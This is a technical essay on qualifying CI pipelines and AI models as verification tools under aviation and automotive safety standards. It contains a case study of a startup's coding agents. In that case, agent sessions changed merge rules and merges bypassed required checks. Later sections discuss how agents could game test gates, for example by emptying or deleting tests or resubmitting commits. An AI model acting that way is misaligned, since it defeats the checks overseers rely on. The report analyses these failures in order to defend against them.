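Eclipse S-CORE's *GitHub Verification Report* nevertheless concludes that GitHub, including the service that runs its CI jobs, needs no qualification. To guard against a false pass, it relies on log analysis and on ensuring that the underlying build and test tools return the right error codes. For several other malfunctions, including running the wrong workflow and skipping required checks, it relies on human review of each proposed change.

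The underlying tools lack such safeguards. Eclipse S-CORE's *Bazel Verification Report* examines Bazel, the program that builds the software and calls the other tools. It lists 14 malfunctions, of which eight require qualification. In one of these, Bazel misreads another tool's return code and treats a failure as a success. In another, it leaves out a required part of the build because it mistakes an outdated stored result for a valid one. GitHub can remain unqualified partly because the project plans to qualify the tools beneath it.

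The security evaluations in all three reports are blank. A project that used coding agents would have to fill them in, since an agent might change a workflow or a stored result.

BMW's work on a backup system for automated driving shows how a company can validate a verification tool. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2020) used the model checker NuSMV to check whether the system would switch correctly to a backup after a failure. They considered it critical if the tool missed a violation, while a false alarm would only create extra work.

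To qualify NuSMV, they put faults into the model's state machines, communication connections and table of failure combinations, then checked whether the tool found them. They tested only a subset of cases because their aim was to show the tool's accuracy, not to cover everything. They also limited who could use it. Independent reviews confirmed that the process complied with ISO 26262. The paper does not report how many faults they injected or how long the work took.

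DO-330 might not accept the same evidence. Da Costa and Martins consider one method for qualifying model-based test tools adequate for ISO 26262 but not for DO-178C in the same form. They explain that DO-330 requires more structured planning and verification of all the tool's capabilities, not just the critical ones. This difference is probably smaller at TQL-5, where the TOR can leave out functions the user does not rely on.

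### Tool classes in industry and rail

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts development tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor without code generation, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable code. EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, uses the same classes.

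A test runner would be T2 under both standards. The company must identify how the tool could fail and take suitable measures, but only T3 tools need evidence that their output conforms to their specification. This is lighter than TQL-5, which requires the project to show that even a verification tool complies with the TOR. The classes do not reflect how likely the rest of the process is to catch a tool's errors, which Slotosch and colleagues consider a weakness of IEC 61508.

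Some standards give even less direction. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires companies to verify tools but doesn't specify what the evidence should be, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Beyond TÜV*. The article suggests that companies in such fields consider filling the gap with the ISO 26262 or DO-330 process. A company that tests AI-written code outside any regulated industry could also use either process.

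### Certificates that vendors can reuse

Many suppliers in the car industry sell tools with a certificate or kit that customers can reuse. Validas' *Tool Qualification* advertises kits for GoogleTest and Bazel, the two tools that need qualification in the S-CORE drafts. It also says that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has certified Validas' qualification process. A kit could save a small team much of the work of writing requirements and tests.

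A certificate is not enough on its own, because a tool's impact and the chance of detecting its errors depend on how each project uses it. TÜV SÜD's slides, *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, treat classifying a tool as a separate step from qualifying it. Qt's *Tool Qualification vs. Product Certification* explains that even with a pre-qualified tool, the development team remains responsible for configuring it correctly and validating its environment.

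Even a certified tool can need more work after a change. Siemens' *Confidence in the Use of Software Tools per ISO 26262*, which promotes one of the company's own kits, warns that changes to a project's workflow or to a tool's certification mean repeating the effort. A team that updated its image every week would still have to check whether each new version matched the certified one.

Aviation goes further and grants the qualification itself only for a specific system, because the credit is for replacing a particular activity on that project. In practice the two industries differ less than this suggests, since an aviation company can also buy a qualification kit and reuse most of its data.

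### What the lighter rules leave to judgement

ISO 26262 saves the most time on tools whose errors people would notice anyway. It lets a team concentrate on the tools that could cause an undetected failure, and the 37-tool example suggests that there can be very few of them. Applying TQL-5 to every tool that affects a test result would be slower and might take time away from improving the tests.

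However, many of the safeguards that keep a tool at TCL1 are human checks, such as reading logs and reviewing code changes. These are the checks a team using coding agents is most likely to drop. If S-CORE stopped reviewing changes, it would lose its stated protection against GitHub running the wrong workflow and would have to rate that malfunction again. The lighter rules could then require as much qualification as the heavier ones.

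Someone also has to catch wrong ratings. Schmid and colleagues note that ISO 26262 requires independent reviews to confirm the work. A software company that borrowed only the TI and TD ratings would have no such reviewer unless it appointed one. Without one, its own engineers could decide that a test that never runs has no effect on safety, which is the conclusion in the GoogleTest draft.

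## Whether an AI model can itself be a qualified checker

A team without time to read logs and review changes may well give that work to another AI model. A model in a pipeline can write tests, review code or judge whether a test result is acceptable. If nobody rechecks the model's conclusions, a project under DO-178C would have to qualify the model for the same reason it would have to qualify a test runner.

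DO-178C's criteria imply that a model that only checks code would need TQL-5. It would need TQL-4 if the software were level A or B and the project also used the model's results to drop another activity. TQL-4 calls for full tool requirements, which nobody can write for a large language model, so TQL-5 is the only realistic target.

### What a person can still check

Once a model has written a test, the pipeline can run it on every later change without the model. If an engineer reviews each test before the project adopts it, the project has verified the model's output and the model needs no qualification. The review has to be careful enough to catch tests that check nothing. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a generated test for a temperature conversion function. The test gets its expected value by calling the function it is testing,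 so it can never fail.

Code review by a model is harder to supervise. An engineer can confirm or reject each problem the model reports, but this only exposes false alarms. To find out what the model missed, the engineer would have to review the code, which is the work the model was supposed to replace. The same applies to a model that judges test results.

Aviation projects that keep a person in charge offer limited guidance on using an AI model as a checker. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that suggests possible hazards based on aviation incident reports. An expert reviews every suggestion before it enters any document relevant to certification. That works because the tool produces candidates that the expert can accept or reject. An AI code reviewer's most important output is often that it found no problems,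 which gives an expert no candidate to examine.

### Four difficulties, and what TQL-5 testing could do about them

TQL-5 treats a tool as a black box, so a model's opaque inner workings are not in themselves an obstacle to qualification. The table lists four other difficulties. DO-330 predates these models, so this assessment is inferred from the standard's objectives.

| Difficulty | What TQL-5 testing could do | What would remain |
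|---|---|---|
| The output varies from run to run | Repeat each case, or fix the settings and confirm that the verdicts stay the same | A repeatable verdict can still be wrong |
| No written requirement fully specifies the behaviour | Test a narrow task that the Tool Operational Requirements (TOR) define precisely | Open-ended tasks, such as finding any design error |
| The supplier updates the model | Identify and archive one version, if the company can keep a copy | Test results for the old version say little about the new one |
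| Nobody knows how many errors the model misses | Measure the miss rate on known defects | Defects in real use may differ from those in the sample |

Variation is the easiest of these to reduce, because a company can make a model's output largely repeatable by running the model on its own machines with fixed settings. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) warns that repeatability is not validation, and that validation evidence is not by itself formal qualification. A repeatable model could miss the same overflow error every time. Its verdict might also change because a programmer renamed a variable. Testers of a conventional tool can often use one case to represent a group of similar inputs, but this is much less safe with a model.

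Specification is a smaller problem at TQL-5 than at higher levels because the TOR only have to state what the user needs, though they still have to be testable. "Report every function that has no requirement label" is testable, but a short script would do the job more reliably. "Report every error that a competent reviewer would report" is closer to what teams want from a model, but it is hard to test because competent reviewers disagree. The best candidates for TQL-5 are probably tasks between these two. For example, an engineer can easily judge whether a comment describes the function below it, but would struggle to write a conventional program that does so.

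How updates affect qualification depends mainly on who controls the model. A supplier that hosts the model could change or withdraw it, and the project would then no longer be using the tool it had qualified. Storing a copy of the model would prevent this. If the project wants a newer version, it has to decide which verification activities to repeat. A script's developers can identify the lines they changed, but retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, so the safe choice would be to repeat all the verification.

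### How many trials a bound on the miss rate needs

Black-box testing can measure how often a model misses errors, but a low rate takes a lot of trials to demonstrate. Suppose the model misses a share *p* of defects. The chance that it catches all of *n* independently chosen defects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

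| Bound on the miss rate | Defects needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance, since adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the bound. The model's miss rate also has to be considerably lower than the bound for it to have a fair chance of catching every defect in the trials. If it misses 0.1% of defects, it has a 74% chance of catching 300 in a row but only a 5% chance of catching 3,000.

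Preparing the defects would take the most time. If an engineer needed ten minutes to create and confirm each one, 3,000 defects would take 500 hours. The team could reuse the defects for the next version of the model, but only if it kept them out of the training data and did not adjust the prompts to catch them.

The trials also have to be independent, so running the model 100 times on one defect can't replace running it on 100 defects. An experiment with coding agents in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) shows how much this matters. It used three small Python services with 46 planted faults. Two other AI models had written two of the services and their faults. A verifier model wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after seeing the code. It did this five times for each service, so it had 230 chances to catch a fault, and it caught 220.

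The reported figures imply that nine of the ten misses came from three faults. The verifier missed one fault in an equipment loan service in all five runs. Two faults in a document service tied certain data to a login session instead of a user, and the verifier missed them in four of ten attempts. Treating the 230 attempts as independent would give a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the miss rate. But the sample contains only 46 faults, and even catching all 46 would give a bound of about 6.5%.

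A bound on the checker's miss rate also applies only to defects like those in the sample, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. If an agent revises its code until the checker approves it, the remaining defects will mainly be ones the checker cannot detect, so the miss rate in use could be much higher than in the trials.

DO-330 sets no acceptable miss rate for a TQL-5 tool. A project could write one into the TOR, along with the kinds of defect it covers, and ask the authority to agree to it in the certification plan. This request would be unusual because such plans may have to explain how the project ensures that a tool is deterministic, and specifying a miss rate means accepting that the tool will sometimes fail.

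### What EASA has said

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explicitly applies the logic of tool qualification to AI tools used by approved organisations, meaning companies that hold an aviation authority's approval for their work. EASA says tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification. An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

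The position does not rule out qualifying a model, and it resembles the steps the Forum describes for ordinary tools. But "fully" is a strict condition. On a plain reading, a team that checked one in ten of a model's reviews would still be relying on the nine in ten it did not check. The paper contributes to an international discussion and is not a rule, and it does not explain how an organisation would qualify a model.

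EASA's broader guidance on AI is still a draft. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, the draft also covers large language models and would allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their use is and a careful evaluation of their performance.

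According to the same post, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. If EASA applied that principle to development tools, a measured miss rate would be a natural form of evidence. But most of the draft's examples, as the post describes them, concern AI that helps pilots or controllers, so the principle may not extend to a code checker.

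EASA treats tools as a separate piece of work. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" for 2024 to 2027, next to the Concept Paper and the rulemaking. EASA has also scheduled a panel on AI-based operational tools in approved organisations at one of its AI events.

EASA's rulemaking may leave AI checkers out at first. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone website, lists "AI verification tools without independent human checks" among the exclusions. The exclusion would not ban these tools, but a company could not use the specifications to qualify one. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was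 awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

### Two standards in preparation

Aviation's first standard for AI has been delayed. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, have been developing it together since 2019, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), also from June, still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans to follow it with a report of supporting information, due in June 2027.

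ED-324 may not help much with qualifying AI checkers, even after publication. Its title refers to aeronautical products that implement AI, such as a landing aid that recognises runways, but a model that reviews code is not part of the product. An applicant might still use the standard's methods for showing that training and test data are representative.

The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, is closer to the subject. According to BSI, the UK standards body, the draft's scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ELISA notes that it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. The series is for industry in general, so an aviation authority would not have to accept a tool qualified under it.

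### Why practitioners keep a person in the loop

Several people who build safety-critical software or sell tools for it think a model cannot yet earn certification credit on its own. Seres has a commercial reason to be optimistic, because his employer, Astra Labs, offers AI-assisted process assurance, but he calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". He proposes that companies track everything AI generates, record whether someone has reviewed it, and use specialised models that they verify for each task.

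Charrier (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI-Based Tooling*, a set of slides from the embedded software company Wind River. Charrier argues that AI results are probabilistic and fit poorly with the predictability expected for qualification. Charrier also asks how the AI was trained and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives or explain its decisions. Until the qualification standard changes, Charrier wants a human in the loop.

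TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box, so the questions about training and explanation matter less than the one about false negatives. A new standard could also take years, and the planned revision of DO-330 may not cover AI models.

NVIDIA has a detailed plan for using a model before then. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level ones. The paper divides the tool's operation into eight phases and analyses how an error could spread from each. Five phases are deterministic, two are mixed, and one relies mainly on a language model.

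The tool cannot edit requirements, and people make the decisions. NVIDIA tunes it to miss as few defects as possible and accepts more false alarms. The engineers expect it to fall in ISO 26262's lowest tool confidence class, which needs no qualification. Its findings may help show that the requirements are adequate, but they must never be the only evidence.

NVIDIA's reason for automating the review is in tension with that classification. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that there are tens of millions of pairs of documents and other work products to compare, and that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days. If people cannot compare all the pairs, the model's check will be the only direct one for many of them. The low classification then depends on later work, such as testing, to reliably catch what the model missed, and another team might have automated that work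 too.

Human supervision has its own weaknesses. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites research in which both experts and novices became complacent about automation, and training alone did not prevent the resulting errors. It also cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. A signature from a reviewer who sees hundreds of correct verdicts a week may therefore add little assurance. EASA also warns that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

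NASA researchers have questioned both the models and the supervision. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can help with assurance arguments, which set out why a system is acceptably safe. Eight of the 14 works they found described a study of how well the models performed. Some of these studies tested models on notation that online manuals explain. Others asked models to reproduce arguments or objections from published examples, which the models may have seen in training. In one of these, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider.

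Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies have not demonstrated efficacy. They add that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people do it. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, and checking code is easier to score than judging a safety argument, but better models do not fix the flaws in the studies' design. A company's test of its checker on famous public bugs would have the same problem.

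Thomas and Wagner (2026) take a more favourable view of models as engineering aids in their SAE paper *Culture Clashes*. They find that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without suitable safeguards, and they warn against both unjustified rejection and over-reliance. They classify uses by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work, and how observable its output is. A model whose approval merges code automatically would be a difficult case on those measures, because it acts alone, its decision affects the product, and a missed error leaves nothing to observe.

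### The case for qualifying a model

The best argument for qualifying a model is a comparison with the people it would replace. The DO-330 committee wanted a tool to be at least as dependable as the manual process, and METR's study of maintainers showed that manual review is far from perfect. Human reviewers don't have to catch 3,000 defects in a row before their sign-off is accepted. At TQL-5, a model that met well-written TOR and was shown to find more defects than the engineers would seem to satisfy the purpose of the standard.

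Such a comparison would also need far fewer trials than the table above lists. Suppose engineers and a model each reviewed code containing the same 200 realistic defects, and the engineers missed 40 while the model missed 20. The 95% upper bound on the model's miss rate would be about 14%, well below the engineers' 20%. A company could run that experiment in a few weeks.

Sion and April provide some of the best evidence for this view. The coding agent's own tests caught about 85% of the planted faults, on average across the three services. A verifier using the same model in a fresh conversation caught about 95%. The agent had implemented some subtle behaviour correctly but never tested it, so its tests would not have caught a later change that broke it. The verifier also raised questions about points the specification left open. Only 0.7% of its tests wrongly rejected correct behaviour, excluding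 tests that the researchers' own software had failed to run.

The study does not show that a model can decide alone. It compared the verifier with the agent's tests, not with human reviewers. Every final program the agent delivered was correct, so the researchers could not measure whether the verifier would have stopped a faulty release. When used as an automatic gate, the verifier's tests blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 cases, and still blocked them in eight after the researchers fixed their software.

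The study also does not settle whether the checker should be a different model from the coder. A verifier from another provider caught only about 85% of the faults, no more than the agent's own tests did. This result comes from one pair of models, and the verifier may have been weaker at the task. Dissimilarity is meant to protect against a shared misreading of the requirements, and the agent did not misread them here.

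Matching a human reviewer's miss rate might not be enough to qualify a model as a checker, mainly because the model may share blind spots with the one that wrote the tests. Suppose the tests miss 100 defects. A human reviewer who catches half of them leaves 50. A model with shared blind spots could leave 80, even if it catches more defects overall. A fair trial would therefore measure how many defects each reviewer finds among those that the rest of the pipeline misses.

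Companies could get much of the benefit without qualifying a model. In Sion and April's experiment, the verifier produced tests, which the researchers froze and ran with ordinary software. A project could have an engineer review such tests against the requirements, then run them with a qualified test runner. Later changes to the model would not affect the tests already approved.

The test runner would need attention first. In the experiment, it called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including correct ones. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers initially counted as invalid. They discovered it after the runs, although the coding agent had pointed it out in one of them. A TQL-5 qualification that included a single test with arguments would have exposed it.

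## What a qualified CI pipeline would have to show, and to whom

Sion and April conclude from their faulty test runner that the infrastructure that runs tests used as evidence also needs verification, and that it should reject a test it cannot execute instead of reporting a failure. In a CI pipeline, this infrastructure also includes the programs that fetch and build the code, the service that starts the jobs, and the merge rule that determines whether a change enters the main branch. Qualifying the runner is of little use if the merge rule handles its results incorrectly.

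### Qualified tools inside CI

Aviation projects can use CI without qualifying the whole pipeline. *Is continuous integration worth the price?*, a 2015 blog post by the avionics software company Advalange, sets out the options under DO-178C. A project can qualify the function that automates the tests and decides pass or fail, have people review the outputs, or combine the two. It can also use CI only as an early warning and do one formal test run at the end without the automation tools. A final run suits software with a few releases a year, but is less suited to a web service, where each merge may reach users the same day.

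*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020) describes a research pipeline at the Technical University of Munich that works much like the ones that now accept AI-written code. The pipeline ran tests and static checks in clean containers and rejected the merge if the tests failed, so developers could merge more often without waiting for a manual review. The team used it to build an experimental system that lets pilots disconnect the autopilot. The team describes its commercial toolchain as qualified but does not report qualifying the CI service or the link between its results and the merge rule. It did not seek certification, so no authority had to decide whether the toolchain's qualification was enough.

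Later aviation work has not filled this gap. *Adopting a DevOps strategy to develop safety-critical embedded software in avionic systems* (Louis and Baron, 2024) proposes a framework for building certification requirements into continuous development. *CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) presents a tool that automates change requests and traceability, but the tool is a proof of concept and is not yet qualified under DO-330.

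The closest precedent comes from the car industry. The software company Codethink designed a CI workflow called the Deterministic Construction Service for building critical software and managing changes to it and to its tools. Exida, a safety certification company, assessed one implementation and qualified it under ISO 26262 for use up to ASIL D, the highest automotive safety level. ELISA's *Certification using the New Approach to Safety* (2021) describes the qualification as recent.

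Albertella, who presented the work for Codethink, explains that the company's engineers first analysed how the process could go wrong and wrote safety requirements as constraints on it. They derived tests from these constraints, then injected faults to show that the safeguards worked. Some constraints became obligations for the user, which an assessor would have to check in each project.

The main claim for the service is that the same inputs always produce identical binary files. The service checks this by comparing the output of two complete builds. If the outputs differ, something outside the project's control has affected at least one of the builds. This comparison is strong evidence about the build but weak evidence about test verdicts, since a faulty test runner could wrongly report a pass after both builds.

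Exida also audits Eclipse S-CORE, the open-source car software project whose draft evaluations exempt GitHub from qualification. *Eclipse S-CORE and AoUs to the Operating System* (Ahmann, 2026) lists seven audits, including one that covered tool management and a later one that covered the enforcement of tool requirements. S-CORE's toolchain includes GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service.

No published proposal appears to apply tool qualification to a pipeline that accepts an agent's code. Recent work focuses on the merge rule or on evidence about the code. *Assay* (2026) describes a merge rule that requires fresh, signed and independently reviewed evidence for every requirement, but the rule does not guarantee that the evidence is sufficient. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) check AI-written Java against formal models that the developer does not have to read, and they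 call the resulting evidence a step toward certification. If nobody reads the models, an error in producing them could go unnoticed, so a DO-178C project would probably have to qualify part of that pipeline.

### Six requirements and the faults that test them

Suppose a company lets a coding agent submit changes to a payment service. The pipeline builds each change, runs the tests and blocks merging if any test fails. Engineers still review the code but no longer recheck the test results so, by analogy with DO-330, this use of the pipeline would fall under Criterion 3 and need TQL-5.

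The Tool Operational Requirements (TOR) should cover the whole path from the submitted change to the merge decision, because a wrong result at any step has the same effect. The pipeline must also start the tests itself, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check" (*Generation and Verification*).

Each requirement in the table comes with seeded faults, which are deliberate mistakes that a working pipeline should catch.

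| No. | The pipeline must | Seeded fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test exactly the code that would enter the main branch | Add a commit with a bug after the tests have started | Block until the new commit passes |
| 2 | Run every test on an approved list | Rename one test file so that the runner can't find it, and mark another test as skipped | Block and name both tests |
| 3 | Report failure if a test fails, crashes, times out or returns nothing | Add one test for each of the four outcomes | Report four failures, each with its cause |
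| 4 | Allow a merge only after an explicit pass from the required check | Make that check fail while a later, unrelated check passes; in a second trial, shut down the machine halfway | Block both times |
| 5 | Stop the agent and the tested code from changing the tests, settings, results or merge rule | Attempt each change with the agent's credentials and from inside the tested code | Refuse every attempt and log it |
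| 6 | Keep the result of every attempt | Add a test that fails the first time and passes the second | Block until a person has investigated |

The company would also need a correct change that uses every kind of test its engineers write, and the pipeline should let this change through. Without this check, a pipeline that blocked every change would appear to meet all six requirements.

Requirement 1 is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose one change renames a function while another adds a call to the old name. Each change passes its tests alone, but the service breaks once both are in the main branch. The pipeline therefore has to test each change combined with the latest main branch.

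For requirement 2, *Assay* uses a simpler check that blocks a merge if fewer tests ran than before. An agent could get around it by deleting a useful test and adding an empty one. A list of named tests would catch that, but an agent could still empty a test and keep its name, so someone still has to review changes to existing tests.

A startup recently had problems related to three of the six requirements within about two weeks. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 merged changes at Bashi AI, a London company that builds credit analysis software. Manji, the company's technical lead, ran many coding agents in parallel through one GitHub account.

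The clearest failure concerned requirement 4. On 1 October 2026 a merge script recorded four changes as having passed their tests. After a failed job ran again, the script read the change's combined status instead of the required check on its latest commit. Three of the changes had failed the check, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. GitHub's merge rule would have caught this, but the company had suspended it during an emergency.

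Requirement 5 failed too. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji treats this as a deliberate exception, but the agents' credentials let them change the setting. Every change to the merge rule in the saved transcripts came from an agent session.

Requirement 1 depends on which branches the rule covers. On 14 October an agent merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds, although six had new commits whose checks had not started. The merges went into working branches that the rule did not protect, and the combined change passed the required check before it entered the main branch. That design was acceptable, but an assessor could judge it only if the TOR named the protected branches.

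Enforcement stayed on from 3 October. From then, all 263 merges into the main branch, apart from those by a dependency-update bot, had a passing check on the exact version merged. Manji confirmed this with a separate script that recomputed the result from GitHub's records, using about a thousand queries for the whole study. A company could run a similar script every night to find merges that had bypassed the rule.

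### What to pin, record and reopen

A short file could hold most of the evidence. Eclipse S-CORE's *Tool Verification Report Template* asks for a tool's version, environment, limits, configuration, possible malfunctions and safeguards. For the payment pipeline, the company would need to pin, or fix at a known version:

- the build tool, the test runner and any library that can affect a verdict;
- the image in which the tests run, identified by a hash of its contents and not by a name such as "latest";
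- the pipeline definition, time limits and approved test list;
- the merge rule and the branches it covers;
- the seeded faults and their expected results.

Each run should record the commit it tested, the version of the main branch that commit was combined with, the result of every attempt, the start and end times, and the machine it ran on. The merge record should name the account that merged the change.

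Eclipse S-CORE pins the version of its build tool, Bazel, in a file in the repository. An agent that can edit the repository could also change that version, so the file needs the same protection as the tests. Pinning also has to be consistent across modules, because qualifying one version of a test framework would not cover a module that used another. Eclipse S-CORE's *Testing* page reports that the versions of its test frameworks are not yet aligned across the project.

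The company should check how long its records last. At Bashi AI, the coding tool deleted transcripts after about 30 days, and the company's GitHub plan did not include API access to the audit log. Manji had to reconstruct the history of the merge rule from a change log and the surviving transcripts.

Known problems need analysis even when the tool is working as designed. According to Manji, GitHub's merge rule accepts a required check that ended as "skipped" or "neutral". This conflicts with requirements 2 and 4. If a team's final job were skipped because an earlier one had failed, the change could still be merged. To prevent this, the company could make the final job run every time and fail unless all the earlier jobs had passed.

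*Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording what coding agents do, lists a similar limitation. The system detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so it counts a failed check as proof. A team could still use it as an activity log, but not to decide what to merge.

Several events should reopen the file:

- a new version of any pinned item, or a change to the machines;
- a new kind of test, or a new permission for the agent;
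- a newly reported problem in one of the tools;
- a seeded fault that gets through, or a real defect that escapes although a test should have blocked it;
- a decision to drop another check, such as code review, which would move the use to Criterion 2.

Most of these events would not require a completely new qualification. AdaCore's *Qualification Material Available for GNATcheck and GNATcoverage* (2011) announced a system for storing each version of a tool with its qualification data, so that engineers could requalify it incrementally. Codethink rebuilds a known piece of software after a tool upgrade and compares the binaries. For a test runner, the nearest equivalent would be to rerun the seeded faults and compare the verdicts, although this could miss a change that none of the faults triggers.

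### Tests that pass by luck

An unstable test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. An engineer at Bashi AI found one in a change an agent had built. The test, which the engineer called "green by luck", had passed in CI but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's computer.

Suppose a bug makes a test fail 60% of the time, independently on each run. A single run misses the bug 40% of the time. If the pipeline retries a failed test up to twice and accepts any pass, it misses the bug with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If it requires three passes in a row, it misses the bug with probability 0.4³, or about 6%.

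Teams retry failed tests because blocking every change that fails a test would also block good code. With 2,000 tests that each fail at random once in 1,000 runs, about 86% of correct changes would have at least one failure. Retrying each failed test once would reduce this to about 0.2%. But teams cannot tell from a retry whether the first failure came from a badly written test or from a real bug that appears only occasionally, such as two payments that sometimes update the same balance at once.

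Under requirement 6, an engineer would have to investigate. If the test is at fault, the company could move it to a separate list of tests that still run but earn no credit. Another test would then have to cover the same requirement. A team with hundreds of unstable tests would find this a lot of work, and probably isn't ready to rely on automatic verdicts.

The records need the same care. Manji's script uses the latest test run that started before the merge, so a failure followed by a lucky pass would satisfy it. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which describes agents that write machine-checked proofs, has a stricter rule that a commit cannot merge if it has ever been rejected. An agent could still submit a trivially different commit to get another try, so the pipeline should count attempts across all versions of a change.

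### Machines the company does not control

Many teams run their tests on a CI provider's machines. The provider can change the operating system, the hardware or the software that starts the jobs. A qualification covers a tool only in its stated environment, so it would need evidence from the machines that run the tests, even if the provider has a good reputation.

Running the tests in a pinned container helps, but the container still uses the host's operating system kernel. The company could avoid this problem by running its own machines. Dmitriev and colleagues used discarded desktop computers, so the hardware need not be expensive, but someone has to maintain and secure it.

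A company that stays with a provider could run the seeded faults every morning, and again whenever the provider reports a new machine image. If the pipeline missed a fault, the company would treat every verdict since the last successful check as unverified. It could also repeat the full test run on its own machines before an important release.

Albertella describes checking a new installation of Codethink's service by building a reference program on it and comparing the binaries. This check would confirm the build but not the test results, because identical binaries can behave differently on machines with different timing or memory.

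### Code that runs beside its judge

Some test frameworks run the code under test in the same process as the code that checks it. With GoogleTest, for example, engineers usually compile the tests, the framework and the code under test into one program. A memory error in the tested code could corrupt the framework's count of failures. The tested code could also end the program and report success before the remaining tests had run.

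A separate supervising program can catch the early exit if it checks for a named result from every test. It cannot reliably detect a forged result, because the tested code can write anything the framework can. A safer arrangement runs the payment service in its own process under a restricted user account. The judge sends it requests and compares the replies with the expected ones. Tests of internal functions usually can't work this way, so the company might claim less credit for them.

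*TLA-Verus* shows how to protect the later steps. Its agents run in a sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights could merge code directly. A separate gatekeeper program keeps a signed log that the agents cannot write to. The server moves the main branch only to a commit that satisfies the merge rules. These measures protect a verdict once the gatekeeper has recorded it, but a forged test result could still enter the log with a valid signature.

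### Who would accept the evidence

An aircraft maker has to satisfy an authority that can ask for the evidence and refuse certification. Most software can be sold without anyone's approval, so a qualified pipeline would need someone else to examine the evidence and act on it. The table gives a judgment of what each candidate for that role could do.

| Who | What they could enforce | Main limitation |
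|---|---|---|
| Customer | Refuse to buy, or make the evidence a contract term | Small customers have little bargaining power or expertise |
| Internal quality team | Stop a merge or release | Management can overrule it |
| Outside auditor or assessor | Report a failed control or withhold a certificate | The company pays for the work and helps set its scope |
| Insurer | Charge more, exclude some losses, or contest a claim that rests on false statements | Little data connects test tools with losses |
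| Product regulator | Order corrections or a recall, or impose a fine | Rules rarely mention test tools, and checks often follow an incident |

Customers already have this role in the car industry. Ahmann explains that S-CORE leaves responsibility for the final system's compliance with the project that puts it into a production car. According to CentOS documentation, carmakers are likewise responsible for certifying their own use of Red Hat's in-vehicle operating system. A carmaker therefore has good reason to demand evidence from its suppliers and can reject a component that lacks it.

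Buyers of ordinary software more often ask for an auditor's report. Bashi AI began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a service company's controls, because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents. One SOC 2 criterion is that a company authorises, tests and approves changes, but the company chooses much of the evidence it gives the auditor.

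Manji expects the auditor to ask whether the required tests passed before each change reached production. GitHub's records can show this, but not what the required check contained at the time, let alone whether the test runner's results were correct. Bashi AI could add a monthly run of the seeded faults to its controls. The auditor could then confirm that the runs took place and that someone acted on any failure. Judging whether the faults were well chosen would take more specialised knowledge.

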